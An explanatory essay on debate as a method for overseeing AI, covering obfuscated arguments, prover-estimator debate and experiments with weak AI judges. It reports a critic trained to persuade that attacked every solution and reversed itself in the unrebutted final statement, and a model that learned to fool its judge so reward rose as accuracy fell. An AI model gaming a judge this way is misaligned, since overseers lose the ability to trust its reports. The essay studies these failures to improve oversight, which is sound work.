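Some omissions are easier to prove than others. If a program doesn't check who is asking for a file, a tester can confirm this by requesting somebody else's file. But running the code won't reveal that an agent left an unfavourable experiment out of its report. Confirming the flag "this report leaves something out" could require searching every record of the project, while "the log for Tuesday shows a run that the report omits" takes a minute to check.

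### An error that nobody can locate

People can also know that an argument contains an error without being able to find it, a problem researchers ran into while studying AI debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models by having two of them argue in short statements before a human judge, who decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that a judge who could not check a whole answer can check the small point on which the argument ends.

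*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between two AIs about a pull request. The reviewing AI says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code explains the calculation step by step. The reviewer disputes a step that uses a library, and the code's author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the installed version behaves differently. The judge now only has to check the installed version, not the rest of the pull request.

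That debate works because the reviewer knows where the flaw is. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A calculation can prove that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. If a number *p* is prime, then 2ᵖ − 2 is divisible by *p*. For 15, 2¹⁵ − 2 is 32,766, which is not divisible by 15, so 15 is not prime.

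Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A calculation can show that it has factors, but finding them is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these two statements must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing more about the factors. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof.

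The dishonest debater can then defend each statement with two more, again chosen so that neither side knows which is false. In a version based on formal logic, Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the four resulting statements is false, and that a debater can keep splitting statements this way indefinitely. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing the error.

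Barnes and Christiano admit that the RSA-2048 example is artificial, because a judge might learn to distrust arguments of that form. Their physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In two honest ones, about 30 statements covered less than half of the argument. Where the two sides disagreed most, one put the probability at about 100% and the other at 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which is a demanding standard. However, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the problem may be less common than it seemed.

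In code, the equivalent is a grade-one flag from someone who has good reason to believe a program is wrong but can't say where. Checking that flag requires finding the flaw, so it is no easier.

### Making the author carry the doubt

An early suggestion was to have both debaters write out their full arguments, so that each could search the other's for contradictions. This works if the arguments are short enough. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, even when the version another AI can judge is short. Doubly-efficient debate, an earlier method, has the same limit. In the pull request example, it would require the author to document how and why every piece of the code works.

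Prover-estimator debate makes the critic's job easier. The author of the argument, called the prover, still splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. It only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could give both statements 50%. The prover has no better estimate, so it has no good objection, and the false argument fails.

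Some correct arguments fail too. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right, the estimator can lower its probability for each step by a tenth of a percentage point, and together these reductions could be enough to reject the conclusion. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly. An honest estimator can beat false arguments on average even when they are unstable. The main results also cover only questions for which both "yes" and "no" answers have checkable proofs, while NP requires such proofs only for "yes" answers.

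The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version is dated July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen proposed a simpler method in October 2026. The critic either picks one of the smaller claims to argue about next or shows that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, in which case the author loses. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the author says an assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it. If that conclusion is false, at most 49 of the papers support the assumption. The table gives the chance that a critic who checks a random one of the supposedly true claims will find a false one. The first and last rows extend their example.

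| What the conclusion needs | Claims the author says are true | False ones, if the conclusion is false | Chance of finding one in a single check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 | 99 | At least 50 | At least 51% |
| A majority of 99 | 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| A majority of 99 | 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% |
| All 99 | 99 | At least 1 | At least 1% |

With a chance of about one in four at each step, a debate three steps deep would catch a false argument about once in 64 attempts. The alternative, checking every claim, could mean reading 99 × 99 × 99, or 970,299, of them. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses only people's verdicts and nothing about how they reach them.

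The claim that a program contains no planted flaw seems to resemble the case in the last row, because one bad line among thousands makes it false. The program's author would need a more robust argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest tests that together make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing. A flag that names the faulty line avoids this difficulty, because the critic already knows where to look and doesn't have to check at random.

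### When the explanation comes from an untrusted AI

The proofs assume that the judge answers the final, simple question correctly. In recent experiments the judge was a weaker AI model, and critics often persuaded it when they were wrong.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates about programming, logic and mathematics. Critics could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, and gave the judge concrete reasons to reject wrong answers, such as a difficult test case for a program. With one pair of models, this raised the judge's accuracy on programming problems by 7.6 percentage points compared with hearing only the side that proposed the solution. But the same judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 88% when the critic was right and only 47% when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap may be because critics make more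 mistakes on harder questions. Still, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably often just accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

Training can make this worse. In *Research update*, Wells and colleagues (2026) rewarded a critic for convincing the judge that solutions to mathematics problems were wrong. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first, then condemned it in the final statement, when the other side could no longer reply. The solutions still improved, so such training may be good enough for someone who only wants better solutions, but it would make it harder to decide which flags are right.

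Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had better results at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. But they had to limit the critic to at most 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The limit also leaves less room for a true explanation, which could be a problem for flaws like Karen Pease's, which took eight steps to explain.

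It is unclear how much extra rounds of argument help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little, but their models had not trained against the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould et al., 2026) selected the answers that best persuaded a judge and found that more rounds made the judge harder to fool. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal could compensate for a weaker judge. Extra rounds may therefore matter mainly when a model has learned to exploit the judge.

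There is much less evidence about the newer methods. Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails* with a very small language model, which learned useless strategies. They blame the training method more than the model's size, but larger models might still do better.

A proof of concept is as useful from an untrusted AI as from anyone else, as long as the checker runs it in isolation on a copy of the code that the AI has not touched. An explanation from an untrusted AI is less useful than one from someone else, because the checker can't assume the AI is trying to help. Yee and Wagner's rule of trusting only answers that the questioner can check independently is a sensible precaution, and it should apply equally when an AI says a flag is false.

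For flaws without a usable proof, a project could require the AI that wrote the code to defend each change with a stable argument, and reject any change it can't defend. This would protect the project from some arguments whose errors nobody can find. It would also reject correct code whenever the AI couldn't find such an argument, and for a large program that could be a lot of code.
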